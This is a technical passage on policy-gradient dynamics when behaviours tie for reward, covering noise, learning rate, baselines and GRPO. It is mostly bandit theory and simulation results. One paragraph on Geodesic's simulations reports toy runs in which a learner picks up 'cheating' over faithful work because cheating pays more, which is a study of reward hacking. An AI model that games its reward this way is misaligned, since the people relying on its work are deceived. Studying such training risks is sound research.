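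The results are consistent because their actor adds the estimated values directly to the logits, without multiplying them by the action probabilities. When every state has its own logits, this is the natural policy gradient. The weights also start at zero, so the initial policy is uniform. In a bandit with exact values, tied actions would therefore keep equal probabilities throughout learning.

The theorem covers the harder case in which the learner must estimate the values during one unbroken run. It assumes the following:

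- There are finitely many states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The policy is a softmax of linear functions of the state's features.
- Expected rewards and next states are also linear in the features.
- At least one optimal policy can get from any state to any other.

Let k be the number of actions and γ the discount factor, which multiplies rewards for each step of delay. For a run of t actor updates with suitable step sizes, the KL divergence from the even policy, averaged over the states that policy visits, never exceeds

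ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²

with probability at least 1 − 1/t^(1/8). A guarantee of 90% thus requires 100 million actor updates.

Hu and colleagues rightly call this a weak bias. In a task with one state and three actions, two of them optimal, the bound keeps the probability of each optimal action above about 0.4% when γ = 0. When γ = 0.9, it would allow one of them to fall below 10⁻⁸⁸. The bound ensures that the learner explores enough for the proof to work, but not that tied actions end up with similar probabilities.

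Even with exact values, the natural gradient need not reach the policy that splits evenly in each state. Suppose that every decision in the two-route example has two options and the policy starts uniform. It then completes route A without error with probability 1/4 and route B with probability 1/64, so the policy learned by natural gradient ends up choosing A 16 times as often as B. Hu and colleagues' even policy would choose each route half the time.

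### Shared parameters

A neural network has no separate logit for each behaviour. Each zₖ depends on the same parameters θ, and for a language model one can take zₖ to be the log-probability of a whole answer. Let hₖ be the gradient of zₖ with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the exact gradient moves the parameters at the rate Σₖ pₖ(rₖ − J)hₖ. The difference z_A − z_B then changes at a rate equal to the dot product of h_A − h_B with this movement:

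d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = Σₖ pₖ(rₖ − J) (h_A − h_B)·hₖ

The dot product hᵢ·hₖ measures how much an update for behaviour k also moves the logit of behaviour i. With separate logits it is 1 when i = k and 0 otherwise, so the formula reduces to (p_A − p_B)(r* − J). With shared parameters, every behaviour the policy produces, including failures, can affect the ratio.

Suppose that A resembles the failing behaviour C. For example, the logarithm method might begin in the same way as a common mistake. Let all three gradients have length 1, with h_A·h_C = 0.5 and the other two dot products zero. Lowering C's logit now lowers A's by half as much. At the starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the contributions to the log-ratio of A to B are:

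| Behaviour | Probability × advantage | (h_A − h_B)·hₖ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.06 | −1 | −0.06 |
| C | −0.16 | 0.5 | −0.08 |
| Total | | | −0.04 |

With separate logits, C's contribution would be zero and the total +0.04. The overlap reverses the direction, so B gains on A even though A is likelier. If the dot products stay constant, B goes on to win:

| Probability of C | A and B with separate logits | A and B when A overlaps with C |
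|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.50 and 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.59 and 0.31 | 0.50 and 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.78 and 0.21 | 0.23 and 0.76 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

With an overlap of ρ, the log-ratio grows at a rate of p_C × [(1 − ρ)p_A − (1 + ρ)p_B]. A therefore wins only if it starts more than (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as likely as B. Without overlap, this threshold would be 1. In the example it is 3, and A starts only 1.67 times as likely as B, so it loses. A behaviour also gains faster if its logit has a longer gradient, because the same update then changes the logit more.

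Gradient overlap between correct answers can have an equally large effect. Suppose that method A has a single wording with probability 0.3, method B has five wordings with probability 0.1 each, and failure has probability 0.2. If every wording has its own logit, the log-ratio of A to any one wording of B grows at 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.04. If all five wordings of B share one gradient, a reward for any of them raises all five, and the log-ratio changes at 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.04. Which behaviour counts as most likely therefore depends on which answers the network adjusts together. Rad and colleagues give each method one logit, which in effect assumes complete sharing within a method and none between methods.

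Shared parameters also make NeuRD behave differently from the natural policy gradient. If the network can move the three logits independently, the full natural gradient corrects for the overlap and keeps the ratio of A to B fixed. NeuRD corrects only for the softmax. In the example where A overlaps with C, NeuRD keeps lowering C's logit at nearly full speed after C has become rare, and A's logit falls with it. The log-ratio of A to B eventually falls by about 0.5 per unit of time, so B takes over much faster than under the plain gradient. Hennes and colleagues limit the size of the logits to avoid numerical problems, and this limit would eventually stop the fall. Sharing parameters doesn't change the optima under an entropy bonus or a KL penalty if the network can represent them, because these objectives depend only on the policy.

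For a language model trained on many problems, the sum in the formula also includes answers to other problems. Dividing by the standard deviation can then change the path as well as the speed, because each problem has its own σ. With large groups, σ is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves 99% of the time, so the division multiplies the nearly solved problem's weight relative to the other by five. If answers to the nearly solved problem favour B's parameters over A's, this reweighting can change which method wins on both problems.

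## Theory and simulation of sampled gradients: learning rate, batch size and chance

Sampling adds noise to the exact gradient, so a behaviour can overtake an equally rewarded one that started out more likely. How often this happens depends mainly on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size (the number of sampled behaviours averaged in each update). When this ratio is small, the starting probabilities determine which behaviour leads for a long stretch of training, whereas a large ratio leaves the outcome to chance.

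### The log-ratio with noise

Lattimore approximates the sampled softmax gradient by a process in continuous time. In this model each update uses one draw, there is no baseline, and rewards vary around their means with a standard deviation of 1. Write L for the log-ratio of A's probability to B's. If A and B both have the best expected reward, r*, Lattimore's equation becomes

dL = η(p_A − p_B)(r* − J) dt + η√(p_A + p_B − (p_A − p_B)²) dW

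where t counts updates and W is a continuous random walk whose variance grows by 1 per update.

The first term, the drift, is the effect of the exact gradient, which favours whichever behaviour is ahead and fades as the average reward J approaches its maximum. The second term is noise with no preferred direction, and it outlasts the drift. Once the failing behaviours have gone, p_A + p_B is 1 and the expression under the root equals 4p_A p_B, which is small only if one of the two behaviours has nearly all the probability.

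In the running example, where A, B and C start with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only C fails, the drift starts at 0.04η per update and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87η, so a single update is nearly all noise. The drift still matters because it grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

Lattimore's approximation includes the randomness of the rewards but not that of the draws. In the running example, the rewards are certain and only the draws vary. Without a baseline, drawing A raises L by 0.8η, drawing B lowers it by 1.2η and drawing C doesn't change it. The average change is 0.04η and the standard deviation is again 0.87η, so the equation describes this case well too. A baseline would change the standard deviation but not the average.

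### Learning rate divided by batch size

Small learning rates need more updates to get equally far, so a fair comparison holds the amount of gradient progress fixed. Measure progress as the learning rate times the number of updates, the unit of time in the exact-gradient calculations. An amount τ of progress takes τ/η updates. If each update averages m draws, it adds a variance of η²v/m to the log-ratio, where v is the expression under the root. The total is

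(τ/η) × η²v/m = τv × η/m

The drift over the same stretch does not depend on the learning rate η or the batch size m. Halving η therefore has the same effect as doubling m. Either change halves the noise variance and doubles the number of draws needed.

One can use this to estimate how often B overtakes A in the running example. Close to an even split, the drift is roughly proportional to L, so it amplifies an early lucky draw just as it amplifies an early lead. Treating it as exactly proportional gives these rough chances that B is ahead:

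| η/m | When C has fallen to 10% | When C has fallen to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.001 | almost 0 | below 0.01% |

With the exact gradient, B would never be ahead. The amplification theorem of Barzdukas and colleagues describes the limit as η/m goes to zero.

The chances rise from left to right because the noise continues while the drift fades, so a small η/m delays the influence of chance but doesn't remove it. Noise becomes important once progress is comparable to m/η, which is 1,000 units in the last row. By then C's probability is below 0.1%, and most people would have stopped training.

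### Picking a winner between two close arms

Lattimore's main negative result concerns a bandit with two nearly tied good arms, whose expected rewards are 1 and 1 − Δ for a small gap Δ, while all the others earn 0. The learner quickly discards the bad arms, and the probability they lose goes to the good arms, which it can hardly distinguish for a long time. Sharing that probability in proportion would do little harm, but the drift gives more to the good arm that is ahead, and at first noise decides which one that is. The learner therefore "picks a winner" at random, in Lattimore's words, and by the time the bad arms have become negligible, that arm has nearly all the probability.

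An informal step in the proof shows what decides the winner. All arms start equally likely. Let s be the total amount by which the logits of the two good arms have risen. While the good arms are still close, the log-ratio of the better to the worse is approximately normally distributed, with

mean 2Δ(e^(s/2) − 1) and variance η(e^s − 1)

The mean comes from the real difference in reward, and the variance comes from sampling. The mean and the standard deviation both grow like e^(s/2), so the ratio between them soon settles at 2Δ/√η. The chance that the better arm wins is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 2Δ/√η. For a gap of 0.002, this gives:

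| Learning rate | Chance that the better arm wins |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52% |
| 0.0001 | 66% |
| 0.000004 (= Δ²) | 98% |

The same approximation covers an exact tie, where Δ is zero. If A starts ahead by a small log-ratio L₀, it wins with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below L₀/√η. For example, if A starts 1.1 times as likely as B, among many failing behaviours, it wins about 62% of the time at a learning rate of 0.1, 83% at 0.01 and 99.9% at 0.001. With batches of m draws, η/m replaces η, so a starting lead is very likely to last if L₀ is large compared with √(η/m).

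The formal theorem measures the damage by regret, the reward lost relative to the best arm. Let T be the number of rounds and k the number of arms. Lattimore assumes that

- k is at least a constant times log(T/Δ), and
- the learning rate lies between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by k.

The expected regret is then at least a constant times TΔ. This linear growth in T means that, with a fixed positive probability, the learner chooses the better arm no more than about half the time throughout the run. The upper limit on the learning rate only simplifies the proof.

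A companion theorem gives a safe range for the learning rate. If η is at most Δ²/(8 log(2T²)), the expected regret is at most of order k log(k) log(T)/η. For a gap of 0.002 and a million rounds, η must be below 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the million updates together amount to less than 0.02 units of gradient progress. The guarantee only becomes informative for far longer runs.

With only two arms, a learning rate just below Δ is enough. The log-ratio's drift is then 2ηp_A p_B Δ, which favours the better arm whichever is ahead. Bad arms change this because they lower the average reward. A better arm that has fallen behind can then lose further ground, as in near ties under the exact gradient.

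Lattimore also simulated the ordinary step-by-step algorithm on this bandit, with a gap of 0.002, and plotted 40 trajectories of the better arm's probability for six learning rates. The plots show the same random choice of winner, which suggests that it isn't an artefact of continuous time. The results were different with only three arms, which Lattimore takes as partial support for the belief that the theorem fails for three arms and that the number of arms must grow with log T.

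Counting the draws of B helps explain why. Once B is rare, draws of B are what can undo A's lead, and each one changes the log-ratio by about 2η times the reward. With one failing behaviour, B's probability falls so slowly under the exact gradient that the number of draws of B grows as the square root of time t, and the accumulated noise can reverse the lead. With many failing behaviours, B's probability falls faster, and the number of draws grows only slightly faster than log t. Reversals are then so slow that the first winner can stay ahead for a time exponential in the number of arms.

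The choice is still not permanent. Lattimore says the argument must fail eventually, because the policy gradient finds the better arm in the limit at any learning rate. In an exact tie, neither arm is better, so there is no particular arm for the learner to return to.

### Convergence at a constant learning rate

The limit theorem that Lattimore refers to comes from *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which proved that the learner converges to the best arm at small constant learning rates. The proof had to handle noise that a constant rate never averages away, and it relies on two properties of the softmax update. First, the noise shrinks along with the gradient as the policy approaches always choosing one action, so the learning rate does not need to be lowered. Second, the update cannot make any action's probability fall faster than in proportion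 to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, so the learner goes on trying every action forever.

*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate. The proof shows that the learner always draws at least two actions infinitely often. The worst of these earns less than the average, so its logit eventually falls without bound. The next worst is then below average, and the argument repeats until only the best action is left.

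Both papers assume that no two arms have the same expected reward. This is a stronger assumption than a unique best arm, and the second proof uses it to put the arms in strict order. Mei and colleagues leave ties as an open problem but believe that the algorithm works with them. Their evidence is that even the exact gradient converges to a mixture of tied arms only from a set of starting points of measure zero, such as those where the tied arms start exactly equal.

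Even a learner that converges in the limit may not get close to the best reward in a run of ordinary length. Mei and colleagues simulated a four-armed bandit with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. They ran it ten times at each of four learning rates, for a million steps per run. At learning rates of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. At the end, one of the ten runs at 100 and three of the ten at 1,000 were still far from the best reward. All four had settled almost entirely on an inferior arm. Another run at 100 recovered after a long period without progress. The 2023 theorem would have required a learning rate below about 0.00007 in this bandit.

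In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues study which learning rates η keep the regret, or total loss, growing only like log T. They assume a unique best arm but allow ties among the others. With two arms and rewards between −1 and 1, there is a sharp threshold near the gap Δ. When η is slightly below Δ, the regret is logarithmic in every such bandit. When η is above Δ, the regret in some bandits grows as a power of T, roughly T^(1 − Δ/η). This is about the square root of T when η is twice the gap, and about T^(4/5) when it is five times the gap.

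The loss comes from a minority of runs that go badly wrong. Baudry and colleagues ran the algorithm 10,000 times on two arms that pay +1 or −1, with average rewards of 0.1 and 0. They counted a run as failed if it lost more than choosing evenly between the arms would have.

| Learning rate | Failed after 5,000 rounds | Failed after 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 (the gap) | 2.3% | 0.5% |
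| 0.2 | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 15.5% |

Runs with small learning rates recover from a bad start much sooner. With ten arms, the final losses fell into two separate clusters, one for runs that found the best arm and one for runs that did not, so an average over all runs would describe neither cluster. At a learning rate of 0.5, about 30% of the runs did not find the best arm.

For k arms, Baudry and colleagues prove that the learning rate must also shrink in proportion to 1/k, and they conjecture a threshold near 2Δ/k. The rate must shrink because the update to the best arm's logit is the same whether there is one other arm or many identical ones, so a learner with many arms needs smaller steps to try them all. Lattimore's theorem requires a much smaller rate, Δ², in some cases. The two results need not conflict, because Baudry and colleagues fix the number of arms and let the run grow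 without limit, whereas in Lattimore's theorem the number of arms limits the length of the run.

All of these thresholds shrink to zero as the gap does. When arms are exactly tied, chance moves the policy between them at any constant learning rate, however small. This movement does not reduce reward, so it does not affect regret.

### Two tied arms never settle

The simplest tie can be worked out directly. Let A and B be the only two arms, with the same distribution of rewards, and let p be the probability of A. The learner has a constant learning rate η, one draw per update and no baseline. A draw that earns a reward R then changes the log-ratio L as follows:

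| Draw | Chance | Change in L |
|---|---|---|
| A | p | +2η(1 − p)R |
| B | 1 − p | −2ηpR |

When both behaviours have an average reward of r, the expected change in the log-ratio is 2ηr[p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p], which is zero, so the log-ratio is a martingale. Its steps are bounded if the rewards are.

By a standard theorem, a martingale with bounded steps either converges to a finite value or repeatedly reaches arbitrarily large positive and negative values. If L converged to a finite value, p would converge to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Unless the reward is always zero, the steps in the table would then not shrink to zero, which contradicts the convergence of L. L must therefore reach arbitrarily large positive and negative values again and again. The policy comes arbitrarily close to always choosing A, later arbitrarily close to always choosing B, and keeps alternating forever.

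The swings get slower because the learner rarely draws an arm whose probability is low. If B's probability is 0.001, the learner draws B on average once in a thousand updates, and with η = 0.1 and a reward of 1, each such draw lowers L by only 0.2. When the reward is always 1, one update adds a variance of 4η²p(1 − p) to L, so the log-ratio moves like a random walk that slows almost to a stop near the pure policies. The policy spends nearly all of a long run close to one arm or the other, and the time it spends in between grows only about as fast as log t.

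The martingale property also gives the chance that A comes to dominate B. If A starts at 0.625 and B at 0.375, L starts at 0.51 and reaches +M before −M with probability (M + 0.51)/(2M), apart from a small correction for overshooting. The table shows the result for three levels of dominance. The times come from approximating L as a continuous random walk, with η = 0.1 and every reward equal to 1.

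| One arm first reaches | Chance that it is A | Average number of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 56% | 5,900 |
| 99.99% | 53% | 500,000 |
| 99.9999% | 52% | 50 million |

The learning rate changes only the times, which are 100-fold longer for η = 0.01. A's starting advantage also has less effect at each level, and in the long run it has none.

After the policy has reached 99% for A, it is certain to reach 99% for B eventually, but the average wait is infinite. The log-ratio may move further out, to some level M, before it returns. The chance of this falls only as 1/M, while the time spent there grows like e^M, so rare, extremely long stays dominate the average. Such a stay would look like convergence in any run of realistic length.

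Cross learning, by contrast, settles permanently on one action. Under Cross's rule with a step size of 0.1, every draw of A that earns a reward of 1 cuts B's probability by a tenth. If B starts at 0.01 and the learner keeps drawing A, B's probabilities over all future draws add up to only 0.1, so the chance that the learner never draws B again is about 90%. Under the softmax gradient, the factor 1 − p shrinks each step as A becomes more likely. B's probability then falls only like 1/(2ηt), whose sum is infinite, so the learner is certain to draw B again. The sampled natural gradient lacks this factor, and Mei and colleagues report that with a constant learning rate it has a positive chance of choosing the same action forever, even an inferior one.

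This case also qualifies their conjecture about ties. Every policy earns the best reward here, so the algorithm trivially maximises reward, but the policy does not converge. If the conjecture also holds for bandits with failing arms, it may hold only for the reward and the total probability of the best arms.

A shrinking learning rate can stop the swings. If the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum, the total variance of L is finite and L converges, so the learner keeps a mixture of the two tied arms. A schedule proportional to 1/t meets this condition, but the slower schedule that Baudry and colleagues recommend for two arms with an unknown gap, √(log(t)/t), does not, because its squares have an infinite sum. When failing behaviours are present, reducing the noise this way does not remove the drift, which continues to favour whichever tied behaviour is ahead, possibly because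 of early chance.

### The match with Kimura's equation

Population geneticists have a standard equation for types that compete while chance affects who reproduces. It is due to Kimura, and it describes how a type's share x changes under selection, mutation and genetic drift, the random change that comes from having a finite population. (Genetic drift corresponds to the noise in the log-ratio equation and not to its drift term.) Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, derive an equation of nearly the same form for a learner with two actions. They use the natural policy gradient with a learning rate α and normally distributed rewards. To leading order, the terms correspond like this:

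| Force | Learner, per update | Kimura's population, per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | αx(1 − x)(r_A − r_B) | x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B) |
| Mutation | ½α²(1 − 2x)c | μ(1 − 2x) |
| Genetic drift (variance) | α²x(1 − x)c | x(1 − x)/N |

Here f is a type's fitness, μ is a mutation rate equal in both directions, and N is the population size. c is the average squared difference between the reward and the baseline, written here for tied actions, which all share the same value. Geneticists assume the three forces when they write the equation, whereas Fabbricatore and Palyulin derive all three from the learning rule by expanding the change in the policy to second order in α.

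The table shows what the learning rate corresponds to in biology. Selection takes 1/α updates to have the effect it has in one unit of Kimura's time. Over those updates, the variance is αx(1 − x)c, so the learner behaves like a population of size 1/(αc), which is 100 when α = 0.01 and c = 1. Averaging over m draws multiplies this size by about m. Selection therefore dominates when batches are large and steps are small, as in a large population, and chance dominates, as in a small one, when the reverse holds. Fabbricatore and Palyulin also compare the learning rate to a temperature, since a higher learning rate makes the policy scatter more widely and helps it leave poor local maxima.

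In a tie, selection vanishes, leaving only mutation and genetic drift. Both are proportional to α²c, so their balance doesn't depend on the learning rate. The actual learner can lock in to one action, but the leading-order equation misses this, and its long-run distribution makes every value of x between 0 and 1 equally likely. The equation assumes that each update changes the logits only slightly. Under the natural gradient, however, drawing an action that has probability x changes its logit by an amount proportional to α/x, which is small only while x is much larger than α. Near a pure policy, the "mutation" therefore consists of rare, very large jumps. Unlike real mutation, it also cannot bring back an action that the learner no longer draws.

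Away from those corners the approximation works well. Fabbricatore and Palyulin simulated 100 runs with average rewards of 1 and −1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting probability of 0.975 on the worse action. The average path agreed with their equation, though this test had a large difference in reward rather than a tie.

The plain softmax gradient resembles genetic drift less closely. For two tied arms whose reward is always 1, the variance of p per unit of gradient progress is 4η[p(1 − p)]³, whereas in genetic drift it is proportional to p(1 − p). The equivalent population size therefore grows as one arm takes over. With η = 0.1, it is 40 at an even split and about 25,000 when one arm has 99%. Genetic drift without mutation eventually eliminates one type in a real population, but under the softmax gradient the random changes in p shrink too quickly near 0 and 1 to eliminate either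 arm.

### Geodesic's simulations

Geodesic simulated sampled updates for three behaviours, two with equal reward and one with less. The simulation used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. All runs started with the two tied behaviours equally likely. The exact gradient would have kept them equal, so every departure from an even split came from sampling.

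Geodesic compared two settings and plotted twenty runs of each, along with an estimate of how the final policies were distributed. The first setting used a lower learning rate, larger batches and more steps than the second. Runs from the same start ended in different places under both settings, but the end points varied less under the first, as expected from its smaller ratio η/m. Because all three variables changed together, we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

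Individual runs also showed the feedback in the drift term. When a run happened to sample one of the tied behaviours more often, later updates tended to reinforce that behaviour. Geodesic attributes much of the final variation to the first few steps, which agrees with the calculation for Lattimore's bandit, where the drift magnifies early noise most.

In a second set of simulations, Geodesic returned to the choice between faithful work and cheating, where cheating earns more. It repeated the small-batch, large-step setting from four starting policies and plotted the exact-gradient path for comparison. From some starting policies, the exact gradient reached the faithful behaviour by the end of the run, but sampled runs from the same policies sometimes produced cheating early and then learned it. A starting policy that is safe under the exact gradient may therefore need a wider margin when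 the gradient is noisy.

Geodesic stresses that these toy models don't prove language models behave the same way. It proposes repeating language-model runs and measuring how the results are distributed and how they depend on the first few steps. It suggests that if the early steps matter that much, developers could start several runs and continue only a good one.

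## Theory and simulation of baselines

A baseline does not change the average update, but it changes the size and direction of individual steps. With sampled gradients, this can determine whether a policy retains two equally rewarded behaviours, settles on one or keeps switching between them.

### The same average from opposite steps

Suppose that two tied arms, A and B, always pay 1, the policy draws A with probability 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.5. With a baseline b, drawing A changes the log-ratio of A to B by 0.1 × (1 − b), and drawing B changes it by −0.9 × (1 − b):

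| Draw | Chance | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Baselines of 0 and 2 also give the same variance, 0.09, but the usual step goes in opposite directions. With a baseline of 0, nine updates in ten make A likelier, which makes the next draw of A likelier too. With a baseline of 2, each draw of A makes A less likely. The effect builds up over a run of identical draws:

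| Baseline | Chance of drawing A 11 times in a row | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.50 |

The probability of drawing A 100 times in a row is about 8% with a baseline of 0 and about 1 in 38,000 with a baseline of 1. With a baseline of 2 it is practically impossible, because repeated draws of A would move the policy to B long before the 100th draw. A low baseline therefore tends to keep the policy near one behaviour for a long time, while with a high baseline, repeated draws of the same behaviour push the policy back towards a mixture.

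This push doesn't make the mixture stable. With a baseline of 2, a rare draw of B moves the log-ratio 0.9 further towards A, which on average cancels the nine small steps back. The policy therefore swings between the extremes forever under any fixed baseline other than 1, just as it does without a baseline. At small learning rates, baselines of 0 and 2 behave almost identically, because the sum of many tiny steps depends mainly on their mean and variance.

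### Failures and the average-reward baseline

In the running example, A, B and C start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only C fails. The changes in the log-ratio of A to B, in multiples of the learning rate, are:

| Draw | Chance | b = 0 | b = 0.8 (average reward) | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.80 | +0.16 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.24 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| Average | | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
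| Standard deviation | | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Using the average reward as the baseline cuts the variance by a factor of 22, as much as averaging 22 draws per update would. With a baseline of 1, only failures move the policy, and every failure widens the lead of whichever tied behaviour is ahead, so B could never overtake A once A was ahead, even though the gradient is sampled.

The baseline also determines what happens once failures have become rare. Without one, draws of A and B keep moving the log-ratio at full strength, so the noise continues after the drift has faded. If the baseline follows the average reward, these movements shrink in proportion to the failure rate. The remaining movement then comes mostly from occasional failures, whose effect favours the more probable behaviour. The policy should therefore stop wandering and slowly converge to whichever behaviour was more probable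 when the noise faded, as it would with the exact gradient.

This holds only if the tied behaviours always succeed. If two methods each succeed 90% of the time, a baseline of 0.9 still leaves an advantage of 0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a failure. The baseline cuts the noise variance to a tenth, but some noise remains after C disappears, so the two methods' relative probabilities keep drifting.

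### Committing and non-committing baselines

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls the effect of a low baseline committal behaviour and the effect of a high baseline non-committal behaviour. It mostly studies the sampled natural gradient, which changes the logit of the sampled action by η(R − b)/p, where p is that action's probability. Because the update is divided by p, sampling a rare action changes the policy a lot.

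The main example Chung and colleagues use is a bandit with three arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy is unfavourable and chooses these arms with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. To test whether raising or lowering the baseline matters apart from its effect on variance, they calculated the baseline that minimises the variance at each step, then shifted it up or down by 0.5. Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so the two shifts give equally noisy gradients. With either the lower baseline or the minimum-variance baseline, some runs of the natural gradient quickly settled on the arm that pays 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run reached the best arm. Every run also reached it when the baseline was the average reward, but more slowly.

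A simpler bandit, with two arms that give rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, shows how a run gets stuck. Even the zero reward is above the baseline, so choosing the worse arm makes it more likely to be chosen again. Chung and colleagues simulated 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three learning rates, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the worse arm, in order of increasing learning rate. They prove that any fixed negative baseline has this risk under the natural gradient. If the learner keeps choosing the worse arm, the log-ratio of its probability to the better arm's grows by at least a constant amount each time. The better arm's probability then falls exponentially, fast enough that the learner may never choose it again.

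A theorem on the three-armed bandit shows that a policy trained with the natural gradient and the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of converging to an inferior arm. Any baseline between the two highest rewards guarantees convergence to the best arm, even though its variance is larger. With such a baseline, drawing the best arm raises its probability and drawing any other arm lowers that arm's probability, so every draw makes the best arm more likely. The direction of the steps therefore matters more here than their variance.

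The plain softmax gradient is safer in theory. Chung and colleagues prove that, for two arms with different average rewards, it converges to the better arm with any bounded baseline, though this can still take very long. In 40 runs on the three-armed bandit from a uniform start, all runs with the other baselines reached the best arm by the end, but some with the lowered baseline did not.

They also used small grid worlds, where an agent walks to one of several goals with different rewards. In a 10 × 10 grid of four rooms, the best goal was in the furthest room, behind rooms with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6. With the natural gradient, lower baselines made the agent's choices less varied sooner, and with the lowest baseline it ended up with a policy that reached no goal in time. Agents with higher baselines earned more reward, but their policies did not fully converge. Results with the plain gradient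 were less consistent. In a 5 × 5 grid with two goals, higher baselines made the agent more likely to reach the better goal, but in the four rooms, shifting the baseline up or down by the same amounts made little difference. When the researchers scaled the shifts to the size of the updates, higher baselines kept the policy more varied but lowered the reward.

None of these tasks had two options tied for best, but the same mechanism applies when two options, A and B, tie. Under the natural gradient with a baseline below the tied reward, repeated draws of A make B's probability fall exponentially, and the learner can settle on A permanently. A baseline above the tied reward prevents this, because A's logit falls by at least a fixed amount each time the learner draws A.

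### Why the average reward prevents lock-in

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) shows that a natural policy gradient learner converges to the best arm with probability 1 when it uses the average reward as a baseline, but can converge to an inferior arm without it. With the baseline, the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Variance cannot explain this benefit, because the variance of the sampled natural gradient grows without bound near a pure policy with or without the baseline. The convergence proof assumes a unique best arm and a baseline equal to the true average reward, which a learner would normally have to estimate. When rewards are noisy, the proof also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the policy converges.

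They explain this by considering a learner that draws the same arm again and again. With the average reward as the baseline, the arm's advantage shrinks as its probability grows, because the average reward approaches the arm's own reward. The other arms' probability then falls no faster than 1/t, rather than exponentially, so the learner is certain to try another arm eventually, as it is under the plain softmax gradient.

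The policy can take a long time to converge to the best arm. In one simulation with 20 arms, the best arm had a mean reward of 0.97, with noise of plus or minus 3, and the second-best had a mean of 0.95. The policy initially chose the second-best arm with probability 0.88, and it mostly chose that arm for about 8 million updates before moving to the best one.

For tied behaviours, the average-reward baseline has a different effect under each gradient. In the running example, the natural gradient gives the log-ratio of A to B no drift, and its random steps shrink along with C's probability. The log-ratio should therefore settle at a finite value. Under the plain gradient the steps shrink too, but the drift towards the leader remains. For tied behaviours that always succeed, with separate logits and a constant learning rate, the expected long-run outcomes are:

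| Gradient | No baseline | Average reward as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | The lead can keep changing hands, ever more slowly | The leader slowly takes over |
| Natural | One behaviour takes over at random | A mixture remains |

### Leave-one-out and GRPO

A leave-one-out baseline, the kind RLOO uses, omits each answer's own reward from the group mean, while GRPO's baseline includes it. With six right answers out of eight, the mean of the whole group is 0.75 and the standard deviation, by which GRPO divides, is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. The advantages are:

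| Method | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 − 5/7 = 0.29 | 0 − 6/7 = −0.86 |
| Group mean only | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| GRPO | 0.25/0.433 = 0.58 | −0.75/0.433 = −1.73 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, one GRPO step on a prompt is the average log-probability gradient of the right answers minus that of the wrong answers, with the difference multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The formula omits any KL penalty and clipping, which limits how far one update can move a probability.

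If A and B always succeed and have separate logits, the formula gives the change in their log-ratio directly:

η × 0.433 × (A's share of the right answers − B's share)

The log-ratio rises by 0.14η if four of the six right answers use A and two use B, and doesn't change if three use each. B therefore gains only if more of the group's right answers use B than A. When the probability of a right answer is split 5 to 3 between A and B, A gains in 60% of groups with six right answers, B gains in 15%, and the ratio doesn't change in the rest.

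A leading method becomes very hard to displace under this rule. Suppose B makes up 1% of correct answers and seven of eight answers are correct. B gains on A only if it supplies at least four of the seven, a chance of about one in three million. Without a baseline, a single draw of B would reduce A's lead. A group baseline therefore makes an early lead last longer, as well as reducing noise.

### When the whole group succeeds

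If all eight answers are right, each reward equals the mean of 1. GRPO's formula then divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. Leave-one-out advantages are also zero. The group therefore does not change the mixture of correct behaviours, even if all eight answers used the same method. Without a baseline, these answers would have made that method more likely.

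The freeze is not permanent, because the next group may contain a failure. With leave-one-out, the average over all groups is still the true gradient, so the few mixed groups carry the whole pressure towards the leader. They just become rarer as the model improves. The table combines the chance of a mixed group of eight with the ratios from the exact-gradient solution of the running example:

| Probability of failure | Ratio of A to B | Groups of eight that are mixed |
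|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.67 | 83% |
| 10% | 1.93 | 57% |
| 1% | 3.8 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 28 | 0.08% |

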